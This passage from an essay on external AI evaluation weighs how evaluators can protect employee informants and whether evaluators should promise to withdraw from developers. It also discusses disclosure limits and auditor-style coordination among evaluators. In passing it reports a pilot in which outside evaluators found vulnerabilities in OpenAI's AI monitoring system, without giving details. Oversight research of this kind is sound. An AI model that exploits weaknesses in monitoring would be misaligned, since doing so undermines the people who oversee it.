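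Evaluators can't stop a developer from dismissing an employee, but they can avoid putting employees at unnecessary risk. Before any conversation, they should tell the employee what they will have to report to the developer. The agreement can name the topics that employees may discuss and require the developer to authorise its official contacts in writing, so that contacts can prove they had permission if they later get into trouble. It can also direct employees who aren't authorised contacts to a board committee instead of their own managers. An evaluator that learns of a problem in conversation should look for logs or documents that prove it, because a finding that rests on one person's account may identify that person.

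An evaluator could also stop work or speak out if a developer punishes an employee who was authorised to talk to it. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It may not have known enough, or its agreement with OpenAI may have prevented it. An agreement could at least allow an evaluator to confirm publicly that a particular employee had permission to talk to it.

### The case for staying

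People who oppose promises to withdraw argue that an evaluator who leaves can no longer learn anything or influence the company. The Hugging Face investigation supports them. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, as Mother Jones reported. If they had withdrawn because two days was too short, the public would know much less about the attack. Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood accepted tight limits on what they could disclose in the summer monitoring pilot. But OpenAI later told them it had fixed every vulnerability they found that affected its working safeguards, though they had not verified the fixes.

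If an evaluator withdraws on principle, the developer might also replace it with a more compliant one. The public would then have only the new evaluator's report, and would be worse informed than if the first evaluator had stayed.

One reply is that a promise to withdraw is meant to change the developer's behaviour before anyone has to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic want credible evaluators involved in their assessments, and a public withdrawal by METR or Apollo would make those assessments less credible. An evaluator known never to leave has given up this bargaining power, so its influence depends on the developer's goodwill.

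Staying can also mislead the public, because people reasonably take an evaluator's presence as a sign that somebody is overseeing the developer. In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Such a warning lets an evaluator keep its access without giving the developer more credibility than the work deserves. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI serves the same purpose, and Apollo considers it an essential part of the agreement, according to TecnoAndroid.

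An evaluator can accept narrow access as long as it can tell readers how narrow the access is. It seems sensible to leave once the developer prevents it from saying so, because its continued presence would then reassure people about things it has not been able to check.

Evaluators can cooperate to make it harder for a client to replace one that withdraws. Under US auditing standards, a new auditor has to ask the previous one about disagreements with management before accepting the job, and the company has to permit a full answer. AI evaluators could adopt the same practice through the AI Evaluator Forum and decline any client that refused permission. A newcomer outside the forum could still take the work, but it would be harder for it to claim that it did not know why the last evaluator left.

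An evaluator loses more by leaving if it needs to test models that a developer uses internally and never releases. It can still test released models from outside, which FAR.AI's promise depends on, and publish what it finds. But it loses all access to the internal models and may be unable to publish what it has already learned about them.
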